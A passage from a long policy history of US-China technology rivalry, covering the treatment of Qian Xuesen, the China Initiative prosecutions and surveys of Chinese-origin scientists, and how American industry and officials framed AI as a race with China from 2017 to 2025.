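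In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen compares the huge sums DARPA spent on AI with the work of Tim Berners-Lee, who created the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no funding. He wonders what would have happened if DARPA's money had gone to networks instead. But the web ran on the internet, whose basic rules Kahn had helped design at DARPA, so the comparison is as much an argument for patient public research as against it.

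The programme's gains were mostly in parallel computing and trained people. DARPA's money helped a new company, Thinking Machines, build computers with up to 65,536 simple processors, and similar methods later became standard in supercomputers. The programme also supported a service that made chips from designs that students and researchers sent in electronically. In 1991 the armed forces began scheduling the movement of troops and supplies with DART, a planning program that grew out of DARPA's AI research. DARPA, which had the most to gain from the claim, said that DART had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

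Japan and the United States both relied mainly on logic and hand-written rules. Most of today's AI descends from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Roland and Shiman say Strategic Computing discounted neural networks, but Carnegie Mellon's researchers used them anyway to steer the truck that reached 62 miles per hour.

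## Scientists under suspicion, from Qian Xuesen to the China Initiative

Rivalry with China has damaged the lives of scientists whom the American government suspected of helping the other side. In 1950 officials began to suspect Qian Xuesen, one of the founders of American rocketry, and in 1955 they sent him to China, where he led the missile programme. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to catch spies, and used it to charge professors with hiding Chinese connections on their grant forms. There were real spies in both periods, but neither Qian nor most of the professors were among them.

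### Qian Xuesen

Qian came from Shanghai to MIT in 1935 and moved to Caltech the next year, where he joined a group of rocket experimenters known as the "Suicide Squad". In 1943 he helped draft the first document to use the name Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the army gave him the rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket scientists, including Wernher von Braun. Army intelligence had already heard allegations that he was a communist.

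The army revoked Qian's security clearance on 6 June 1950. Communists had won the Chinese civil war the year before, and in January Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The suspicion of Qian had some basis, because he had gone to meetings of a Communist Party group in Pasadena organized by the chemist Sidney Weinbaum. Qian's teacher, Theodore von Kármán, later wrote that the FBI began to investigate Qian when he refused to testify against Weinbaum, who went to prison for perjury. But nobody produced evidence that Qian had passed on a secret.

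Qian announced that he would resign from Caltech and prepared to visit China. In August the company packing his belongings told customs officials that some of his papers were marked "Secret" and "Confidential". Officials raided the warehouse, and in September the immigration service detained him for two weeks. The papers, which included lecture notes, logarithm tables and newspaper cuttings about the Fuchs case, turned out to contain nothing classified.

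In April 1951 the government declared Qian subject to deportation, but it also forbade him to leave Los Angeles County, so that his knowledge would go out of date before China could use it. He kept teaching at Caltech under surveillance and wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), which became a standard text on automatic control. In August 1955, after long secret negotiations with China, Washington let him leave, amid rumours that it was exchanging him for 11 captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, who was under secretary of the navy in 1950 and had tried to keep Qian in the country, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

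China put Qian in charge of its new missile institute in 1956. He led the development of the Dongfeng ballistic missiles, and his research was the basis of the Long March rockets that later carried Chinese astronauts. China would probably have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union gave it rockets to copy in the late 1950s. But the policy still failed by its own standards, because the United States lost an expert to its rival.

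Qian's later career is poor evidence that the FBI was right about his beliefs in 1950. He became a favourite of the Chinese state, and in 1989 he called the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square "evil elements", but by then he had spent five years under American surveillance and more than thirty in a one-party state. He apparently applied for American citizenship in 1949, though his wife later denied it.

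### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, saying that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "Enough is enough" (quoted in Lewis, *Criminalizing China*). Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice (2020) justified the programme by stating that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of its trade secret cases had at least some connection with China. Both figures cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they do not show China's share of all trade secret theft.

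The theft was real, though. *Department of Justice China-Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020), a list by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans, includes guilty pleas by a former CIA officer and a former defence intelligence officer, and a prison sentence for a scientist who stole engineered rice. The law firm Dechert reports in *Department of Justice Year-End Update Shows “China Initiative” Prosecutions Are Alive* (2021) that prosecutors also convicted a Chinese government official that year of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets.

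But most of the programme's cases against academics were different. Scientists who apply for federal grants must declare their other funding and appointments, and many of the charges were for leaving out Chinese posts or money. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. The journalists Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao found in 2021 that "China Initiative" had come to mean any case with a link to China, and that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

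Few of the academic cases went well for the government. By one count of 28 prosecutions, eight ended in a conviction or guilty plea, and none of the professors of Chinese descent among them had committed espionage or theft. That count clearly leaves out many of the spying cases, because the Justice Department had published 39 examples of "China-related" cases by March 2020.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial. The FBI had investigated him for 21 months, and an agent admitted making false statements during the investigation. A judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Zhengdong Cheng spent 13 months in jail after his arrest in August 2020, and in 2022 a court convicted him of making two false statements. Some defendants had broken the law, but even Cheng's offence had little to do with the theft that Sessions had described.

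### Gang Chen

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen on 14 January 2021. Born in China and by then an American citizen, he had taught at MIT since 2001 and had run its mechanical engineering department. Prosecutors accused him of failing to disclose ties to Chinese universities and funding from them. They had brought a similar case against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who was not of Chinese descent. The Wire China reports that the reaction to Chen's arrest was very different, with outrage across MIT almost at once.

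Chen's laboratory closed and his research group broke up. In January 2022 the government dropped every charge and, as Dechert noted in *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*, admitted that it could no longer meet its burden of proof. "In the end, you're treated like a spy," Chen told the *New York Times*.

People could also lose their careers without being charged. One common estimate is that 250 academics lost their jobs, more than the 150 whom Xie and colleagues say the initiative openly investigated. The estimate therefore probably includes people whom universities and grant agencies forced out through their own inquiries.

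### Why the department ended it

The Justice Department abandoned the China Initiative's name and framework on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, explained the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but said that by grouping cases under the name of one country, the department had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard of proof to people with ties to China. He also worried that the grant cases were frightening scientists away from the United States.

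Olsen changed the procedure as well as the name. His division would supervise academic cases and look for evidence that a scientist had intended to deceive, that the omission mattered, and that it affected national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their forms could generally expect to avoid prosecution. He also said the Chinese government "stands apart" from other hostile states, and promised to keep prosecuting its agents.

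Defenders of the initiative thought he had given in to pressure. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, noted that his decision followed demands from "left-leaning" civil liberties groups and press reports about failing cases. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme, but it did not become law. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by ITIF, another Washington think tank, described Chinese espionage as an elaborate system that uses hackers, corrupt employees and sham research partnerships.

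Much of this evidence supports the government's worry better than it supports the initiative's methods. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeats a claim by Christopher Wray, the former FBI director, that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if the whole staff worked only on China. If so, checking professors' grant forms was a poor use of investigators' time. Suspecting people because of their nationality also misses many spies. In CSIS's *Intellectual Property Protection and Open Academic Exchange*, a survey of 160 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage found that people who were not Chinese nationals, usually American citizens, carried out 26 per cent of them.

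### A frightened profession

Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and his colleagues tried to measure how the initiative affected scientists who were never charged. They ran an online survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. These are the main answers from their 2022 preprint.

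| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It is harder to recruit top international students than five years ago | 86% |
| I do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| I am worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| I have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| I want to avoid applying for federal grants (past grant holders only) | 45% |
| I am afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| I feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

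Of the respondents, 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among the 445 who meant to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to avoid grants, and junior staff were among the most likely to think of leaving the United States.

The sample was not random, because there is no national list of such scientists to draw from. Xie and colleagues warn that the people who chose to answer were probably more worried than those who didn't, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Both biases would exaggerate the harm. The researchers also ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest. They are reassured by two similar surveys with similar results, but those may have attracted the same kind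 of respondent. The true figures are probably lower, but only a very large bias would make 72 per cent unimportant.

### Who left

Scientists who consider leaving may not go, so Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' moves through the institutions named on more than 2.3 million papers. They compared the number of Chinese-origin scientists who returned to China from the United States each year with the number in 2005 to 2010. By 2018, the number was four to five times as high for junior scientists and three to four times as high for those with at least 25 publications. By 2021, it was five to six times as high in every field except the life sciences.

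This is weak evidence that the initiative drove people out. The number leaving had been rising steadily for years, as China spent more on research and offered better jobs, and it rose only somewhat faster after 2018. The pandemic, which brought attacks on Asian Americans, began in the middle of the period. A comparison with Chinese scientists in Canada or Britain might have separated these causes, but Xie and colleagues compared only fields and seniority levels within the United States.

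The life sciences are a useful check because many of the disclosure cases involved applications to the National Institutes of Health. In that field, the return of junior scientists to China slowed, while the return of experienced scientists, who are more likely to hold grants, sped up after 2019. This fits the idea that prosecutions pushed some senior scientists out, but not a general flight. Even in 2021, very few returned compared with the number who stayed, and about 87 per cent of Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay in the United States.

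A few departures could still matter a great deal, as Qian's did. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision laboratory at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and he now leads the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. An article that spread on Chinese social media jokingly thanked Donald Trump for sending him back. Zhu also had good professional reasons to go, so the article may overstate Trump's role.

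### Rivalry talk or enforcement?

The way investigators and prosecutors worked caused the direct harm, some of it before the China Initiative and the talk of an AI race. In October 2014 the government arrested Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio, on suspicion of spying. Prosecutors dropped the charges five months later without explanation, but the service still dismissed her in 2016. A federal employment board later called her "a victim of gross injustice".

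*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, by the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim (2021), examined cases from 1996 to 2020, most of them older than the initiative. Court files do not record race, so Kim inferred it from defendants' names and used Google searches for ambiguous ones such as Lee and Park, according to MIT Technology Review. He studied only charges of economic espionage and trade secret theft, which leaves out the grant cases.

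The survey by Xie and colleagues comes closest to separating fear caused by political rhetoric from fear caused by enforcement. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent of respondents chose government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hate and violence. Only 38 per cent chose American officials' attacks on the Chinese government or its policies. Such rhetoric may still have made both investigations and violence more likely.

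The rivalry with China determined where investigators looked. In February 2020 Wray said the FBI had about a thousand investigations into China's attempted theft of American technology, and in June he said more than 2,000 led back to the Chinese government. The two figures may not count the same things, but they leave little doubt that China was a priority for the FBI. An office that has to bring China cases will find incomplete forms more easily than spies. Trump reportedly said that "almost every student" from China was a spy, which gave investigators no reason to be careful.

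Olsen's reforms suggest that much of the damage was avoidable. He still treated China as the leading threat but asked for better evidence of intent and harm. If prosecutors had followed those rules from 2018, they might never have charged Chen or Hu, and they could still have convicted the two former intelligence officers. Much of Qian's treatment, by contrast, came directly from rivalry, since the government held him for five years to keep his knowledge from China.

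### "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Kerry McInerney, who studies AI and race, puts more of the blame on the language. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), she argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear of invasion and domination from Asia. She says this talk presents China and the West as civilizations that cannot coexist, and treats Chinese people, including those living in America, as extensions of the Chinese state. She regards the China Initiative as an example of Chinese people being treated this way.

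In 2022 and 2023 she collected articles through daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race", chose those that seemed relevant, and analysed their wording. This method can show that influential people use such language, but not how common it is. She also did not compare it with the way Americans write about Russia.

Some of her examples are strong. Craig Smith, a journalist who worked with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which its citizens accept limits on their freedom. In 2023 Richard Moore, an American general, defended the ethics of his country's military AI by saying that "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". Both men explained policy by ancestry or religion and paid little attention to who holds power in Beijing.

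Other examples do not support her. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council wrote that Sputnik awoke America's "animal spirits", the economist John Maynard Keynes's term for the confidence that makes people invest, but she takes the phrase to portray the race as a struggle between animals. The defence analyst Paul Scharre used the evolution of predators and prey to explain why weapons might get faster, and she finds an echo of eugenics in the passage. She also attributes to Olsen a remark that prosecutors had "terrified the entire research community" and that this was the point of deterrence. That is hard to reconcile with his speech, which gave scientists' fear as a reason to end the programme.

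Earlier races also show that a rival does not have to be Asian to cause alarm. The British in 1909 suspected the Germans of lying about their ships, and Americans in the 1950s credited the Soviets with hundreds of missiles they did not have. McInerney's best answer to this is Japan, a democracy and an ally, whose success in the 1980s still provoked racial abuse. In 1982, the year the Fifth Generation institute opened, two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death, blaming him for the loss of American car workers' jobs. Other groups have also suffered for a foreign government's actions, as when British crowds attacked German-owned shops in 1915, but Britain and Germany were then at war.

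The connection with AI is the weakest part of the argument. The Justice Department's stated reasons for the initiative were trade practices and stolen secrets, and its best-known academic cases had nothing to do with an AI race. Hostility to China's government could have produced both the prosecutions and the talk of an AI race without either causing the other. Belligerent talk about China is also not always racial. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, telling investors that "we are at war with China". The statement is reckless, but it is about a state and makes no claim about Chinese people.

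In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". A student could still come under suspicion for holding a Chinese passport and studying in one of those fields. But in August, during trade talks with Beijing, Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

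## How AI came to be described as a race, 2017 to early 2025

Americans began to describe AI as a race with China in 2017, after the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in the technology by 2030. Over the next eight years, executives, officials and politicians used this description to argue for research money, military contracts, limits on selling chips to China and a new Manhattan Project. They got much of what they asked for, except the Manhattan Project, and by 2025 the American government had changed its definition of winning.

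Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Liu, traces the technology industry's part in describing AI as a race. It draws on a May 2026 preprint that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, all critics of the race description. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which also funded some of the research institutes in the story.

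### A Chinese plan and its American readers

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made it available in English within two weeks. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and aimed to give China a first-mover advantage. It predicted that AI would strengthen national defence and called for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

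In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council wrote that the main developed countries had already made AI a national strategy, and admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Much of the plan dealt with domestic concerns such as slower growth, an ageing population and social order. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called the plan's goal for 2030 "attention-grabbing" and noted that China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets.

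On 1 November 2017, Eric Schmidt described the plan to an audience at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also chaired a Pentagon advisory board. His summary went beyond the plan's text, as the transcript shows (CNAS, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, 2017).

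| Year | The State Council's goal | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | "they will be better than us" |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

Schmidt told the audience that the Chinese government had said this. His own forecast was milder. He said China might be at about the same level as the United States in five years. A State Department official in the room soon misquoted him as saying that China would be ahead by 2020, though even his summary of the Chinese plan had China only catching up by then. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented that summary as a prediction, and the Washington Examiner's *Google* attributed the plan to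 dominate AI to China's military.

Schmidt was wary of the phrase "arms race", and answered the official by asking whether there was going to be one. He wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and visas for foreign scientists. President Trump's budget request for 2018 would have cut basic science by 4.3 billion dollars, about 13 per cent. Schmidt reminded his audience of what the government had built after Sputnik. On whether to act from fear or from leadership, he said, "I don't care how we get there". Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) reports that Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, made the same comparison with Sputnik that week.

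### An "AGI Manhattan Project"

Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human intelligence in every area. The story comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and summarized in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), intelligence agencies looked for such a project and found no evidence of one. One official concluded that Altman had used the claim as a "sales pitch".

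This story is damaging to Altman, and it rests on reporting done about nine years later. Failing to find a secret project doesn't prove there was none, as General Groves insisted about the Germans, and Altman may have believed a rumour. But he was asking for money based on a claim about a foreign government that the agencies could check far better than he could. The US government did not provide the billions, and OpenAI later raised 13 billion dollars from Microsoft.

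The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's executives had once favoured a "countries plan" to play world leaders against one another. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* also gives a gentler account, in which the discussion was about how to encourage nations to cooperate. The New Yorker said it had seen documents from the time, and that the company dropped the plan only after employees talked of resigning.

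### Facebook, the Pentagon and a commission

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies, and said that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind competitors under looser rules. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. Congress passed no general privacy law, but it had also failed to pass one before China became part of the debate.

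While Zuckerberg was asking the government to hold back, others, including Schmidt, kept pressing it to fund research. Fortune (2020) reported a proposal to spend 25 billion dollars a year on AI research by 2025. At the time, the White House was planning 2 billion for non-military work by 2022. Will Hurd, a Republican congressman preparing a national AI strategy, called China the biggest threat several times in one talk. According to Fortune, the politicians and Schmidt, who had a huge holding in Alphabet and stakes in AI start-ups, were stoking fear of China to create urgency.

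Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the advisory body that told Congress in 2021 that the United States must win. According to Liu, many of its members came from the industry. Its report asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and technology companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The AI Now Institute says that in these years the race went from an occasional talking point to an established position shared by government, the military and industry.

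The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from about 800 million dollars for 2021 to 1.8 billion for 2024. Companies that sold AI to the armed forces had been asking for more spending. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that the country that brought AI into its armed forces fastest would win, and that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth 249 million dollars in 2022. Liu shows that the warnings and the contracts came in the same years, but not that one led to the other.

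### The export controls of October 2022

In 2017 Schmidt doubted that export limits would work on AI, because everyone knew the mathematics and there was no equivalent of the uranium needed for a bomb. By 2021 his commission thought that export limits on chipmaking machines could work. In October 2022 the Biden administration went further and restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines and related technical support. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls this a decisive shift from penalties on particular companies to control over the computing power behind the most capable AI. The government tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024.

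The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing the military uses of advanced chips and China's surveillance of its citizens. Some officials behind the policy also had a larger concern. Liu cites a WIRED report that credits much of the groundwork to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University institute, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on threats to human survival at Oxford, and then for Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown institute and RAND, where Daniel Ellsberg and Albert Wohlstetter had worked.

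OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT less than two months after the October rule. According to Liu, three ideas then spread among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival. Because these ideas spread mostly after October 2022, they explain the later tightening better than they explain the original rule. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials, whatever they said in public, had privately calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

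The controls are some evidence against the idea that the industry invented the race for its own profit, because they cost American chipmakers sales in China. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called export controls "misguided". It designed a weaker chip, the H800, that it could still sell to China under the first rule.

### "Situational Awareness" and a second Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He argued that AI would decide the balance of military power and that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend trillions of dollars on computing power and electricity. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, after people in Silicon Valley had discussed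 it for years.

Aschenbrenner's claim about China was weaker than the one Altman had reportedly made seven years earlier. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI, which implies that it had not yet done so in 2024. If so, his own programme was one of the things most likely to alert it, as American bomb-making had alerted the Soviet Union. He proposed building up the lead and guarding the secrets before that happened. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, had already complained in Fortune (2024) that American laboratories were poorly protected against spies, and compared AGI with the atomic bomb.

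Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a more diplomatic version of the plan that autumn in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed that a coalition of democracies should advance quickly while denying its rivals chips. Authoritarian countries could either become democratic and share the economic benefits or face a better-armed coalition. He called this an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND.

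In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress create a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to give leading AI and data-centre companies multi-year contracts. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a military software company. Congress had not created the programme when President Trump took office in January.

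The plan also had practical problems. *America's Superintelligence Project* examined how such a project might work and how it could fail, drawing on a year's work and more than 100 interviews, including with special forces and intelligence professionals. It supported deeper government involvement but warned that a national project would not be easy to set up or keep secure.

### DeepSeek

Days before the inauguration, Altman told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to The Japan Times (2025), which cited three people familiar with the call. Altman was preparing to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to 500 billion dollars in American data centres. The announcement would put OpenAI at the centre of the new government's plans for AI.

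The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 came close to the best American models at solving problems step by step, and anyone could download it free. The next day Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", with a link to a five-point plan. By the end of the month Andreessen had called R1 the "Sputnik moment" of AI, Nvidia had lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value in a single day, and Trump had called the model a wake-up call.

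Like Sputnik, R1 was a real achievement that surprised people who had assumed America was comfortably ahead. But the Soviets had built their own rocket, while DeepSeek trained R1 on American-designed chips, the H800s that Nvidia had made to comply with the 2022 rule. People could therefore take R1 as proof that the export controls had failed, because China had caught up anyway, or conclude, as Amodei did, that the controls had a loophole and should be tighter.

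Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that R1 came out. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But R1 had nothing to do with the decision, since Trump had promised to cancel the order months earlier, during his campaign.

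### Lobbying and belief

In early 2025, when the government invited comments on its planned AI strategy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Liu's account, invoked it in every policy proposal, including those on data centres and the government's own use of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and finds that Anthropic and Google also appealed to international competition in their comments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries, and that several senators then followed them in linking free development of AI to American values. The senators may have needed little persuading, since politicians such as Hurd had been talking this way for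 years.

Motives are harder to establish. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that many of the race's prominent promoters stand to gain from it through investments and friendlier rules. They do, but they may also believe what they say. After his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than 1.5 billion dollars and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gave him a reason to keep promoting the race, but someone who believed his forecast would also make those investments. Schmidt was open about his interest in 2017, when he said he wanted Iran's computer scientists in America, working for Google.

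Amodei's case is similar. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain if they had fewer chips. But its founders left OpenAI because that company's pace alarmed them, and they have reasons unrelated to Anthropic's revenue to fear powerful AI in the hands of a dictatorship. The evidence of insincerity is strongest against Altman, and even that is one official's opinion. None of these people has made an admission like that of Robert Cooper, the DARPA director who said he had trundled out the Japanese as enemies to win money from Congress.

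*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry with earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had both privileged information and a narrow interest in rivalry. The comparison is partly right. In the 1950s the American air force had intelligence about Soviet missiles that its critics could not see. AI companies know much more than officials do about what AI can do, but there is little reason to think they know more about what the Chinese government intends.

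### From getting there first to selling everywhere

Many of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the idea that it was imminent was "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If AGI was not close, there was less reason to keep chips from China regardless of the consequences. Sacks described the new goal in commercial terms, saying America would win when "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted this aim, along with faster building of data centres and fewer rules.

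The two goals call for opposite policies on selling advanced chips to China. If the first country to build AGI gains permanent power, every chip sold shortens America's lead. If the contest is for customers, refusing to sell leaves the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, who will use the income to improve. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. The contest for customers looks more like the trade rivalry with Japan in the 1980s than like an arms race, although officials went on calling it a race.

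The change also favoured a different group of companies. Anthropic had supported the Biden administration's approach, while Nvidia and the trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had resisted tighter controls. Krishnan came from Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior appointees on AI, came from Scale AI. Sacks had invested in several AI companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave a million dollars to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. These ties do not show that the money changed the policy. Krishnan and Sacks had commercial reasons to prefer exports, but there was also a respectable argument for exports.

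The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds more continuity between the administrations than people often assume, because both made policy around competing with China. That is fair, but officials who agreed that China was the rival could disagree bitterly about what to do. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. The government planned to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In September 2025, at the event reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said the United States was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but thought it was good for America to spread its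 technology around the world.

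## Are the United States and China racing?

The United States and China are competing over AI, but whether they are racing depends on what they are competing for. An arms race needs two participants with the same goal, each aware of the other's effort and reacting to it. American companies are trying to build superintelligence, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build it first. In the economic use of AI, the two countries are commercial rivals. Their armed forces come closest to an arms race, because each is building AI into its weapons and studying what the other does.

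### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI, that China is not in the race Americans describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks companies, most of them American, are racing to AGI, and he accepts that the two countries are rivals. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that some competition is inevitable for now and that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent.

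Chinese policy documents are his best evidence. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan (March 2026) says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) reports that the recommendations for the plan define AI as a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

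The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's top leaders first used it in 2023, and a couple of months later an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can do many tasks.

The second piece of evidence is computing power. In *An anon asks the question*, a 2025 debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk between someone who believed China was racing and a sceptic, the sceptic pointed out that American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips, while China's chips were spread across many small, underused clusters. One Chinese ministry had listed AGI as a funding priority alongside the Metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described called for data centres with 1,024 chips. A year later the publication Transformer still found no concerted government effort to pool computing power.

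Private investment in AI is also far lower in China. American private investment reached 285.9 billion dollars in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field cited in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. According to the index, this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because much of it comes through the state.

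The evidence from chips and money is weaker than it looks. The believer in the debate pointed out that a government that wanted to race but could not buy the best chips would also have small clusters. The sceptic replied that China had added an estimated million AI chips in 2024, enough for several large clusters if anyone had wanted to build them. That is a good answer for 2024, but a small effort can grow quickly once a government changes its mind, as the Soviet atomic project did after Hiroshima.

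### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls it his company's ultimate goal. In 2025 Alibaba promised about 52 billion dollars over three years for computing infrastructure, while Amazon spent 77.8 billion in 2024 alone. These companies have the same goal as their American rivals, so there is some race between the two countries at the company level.

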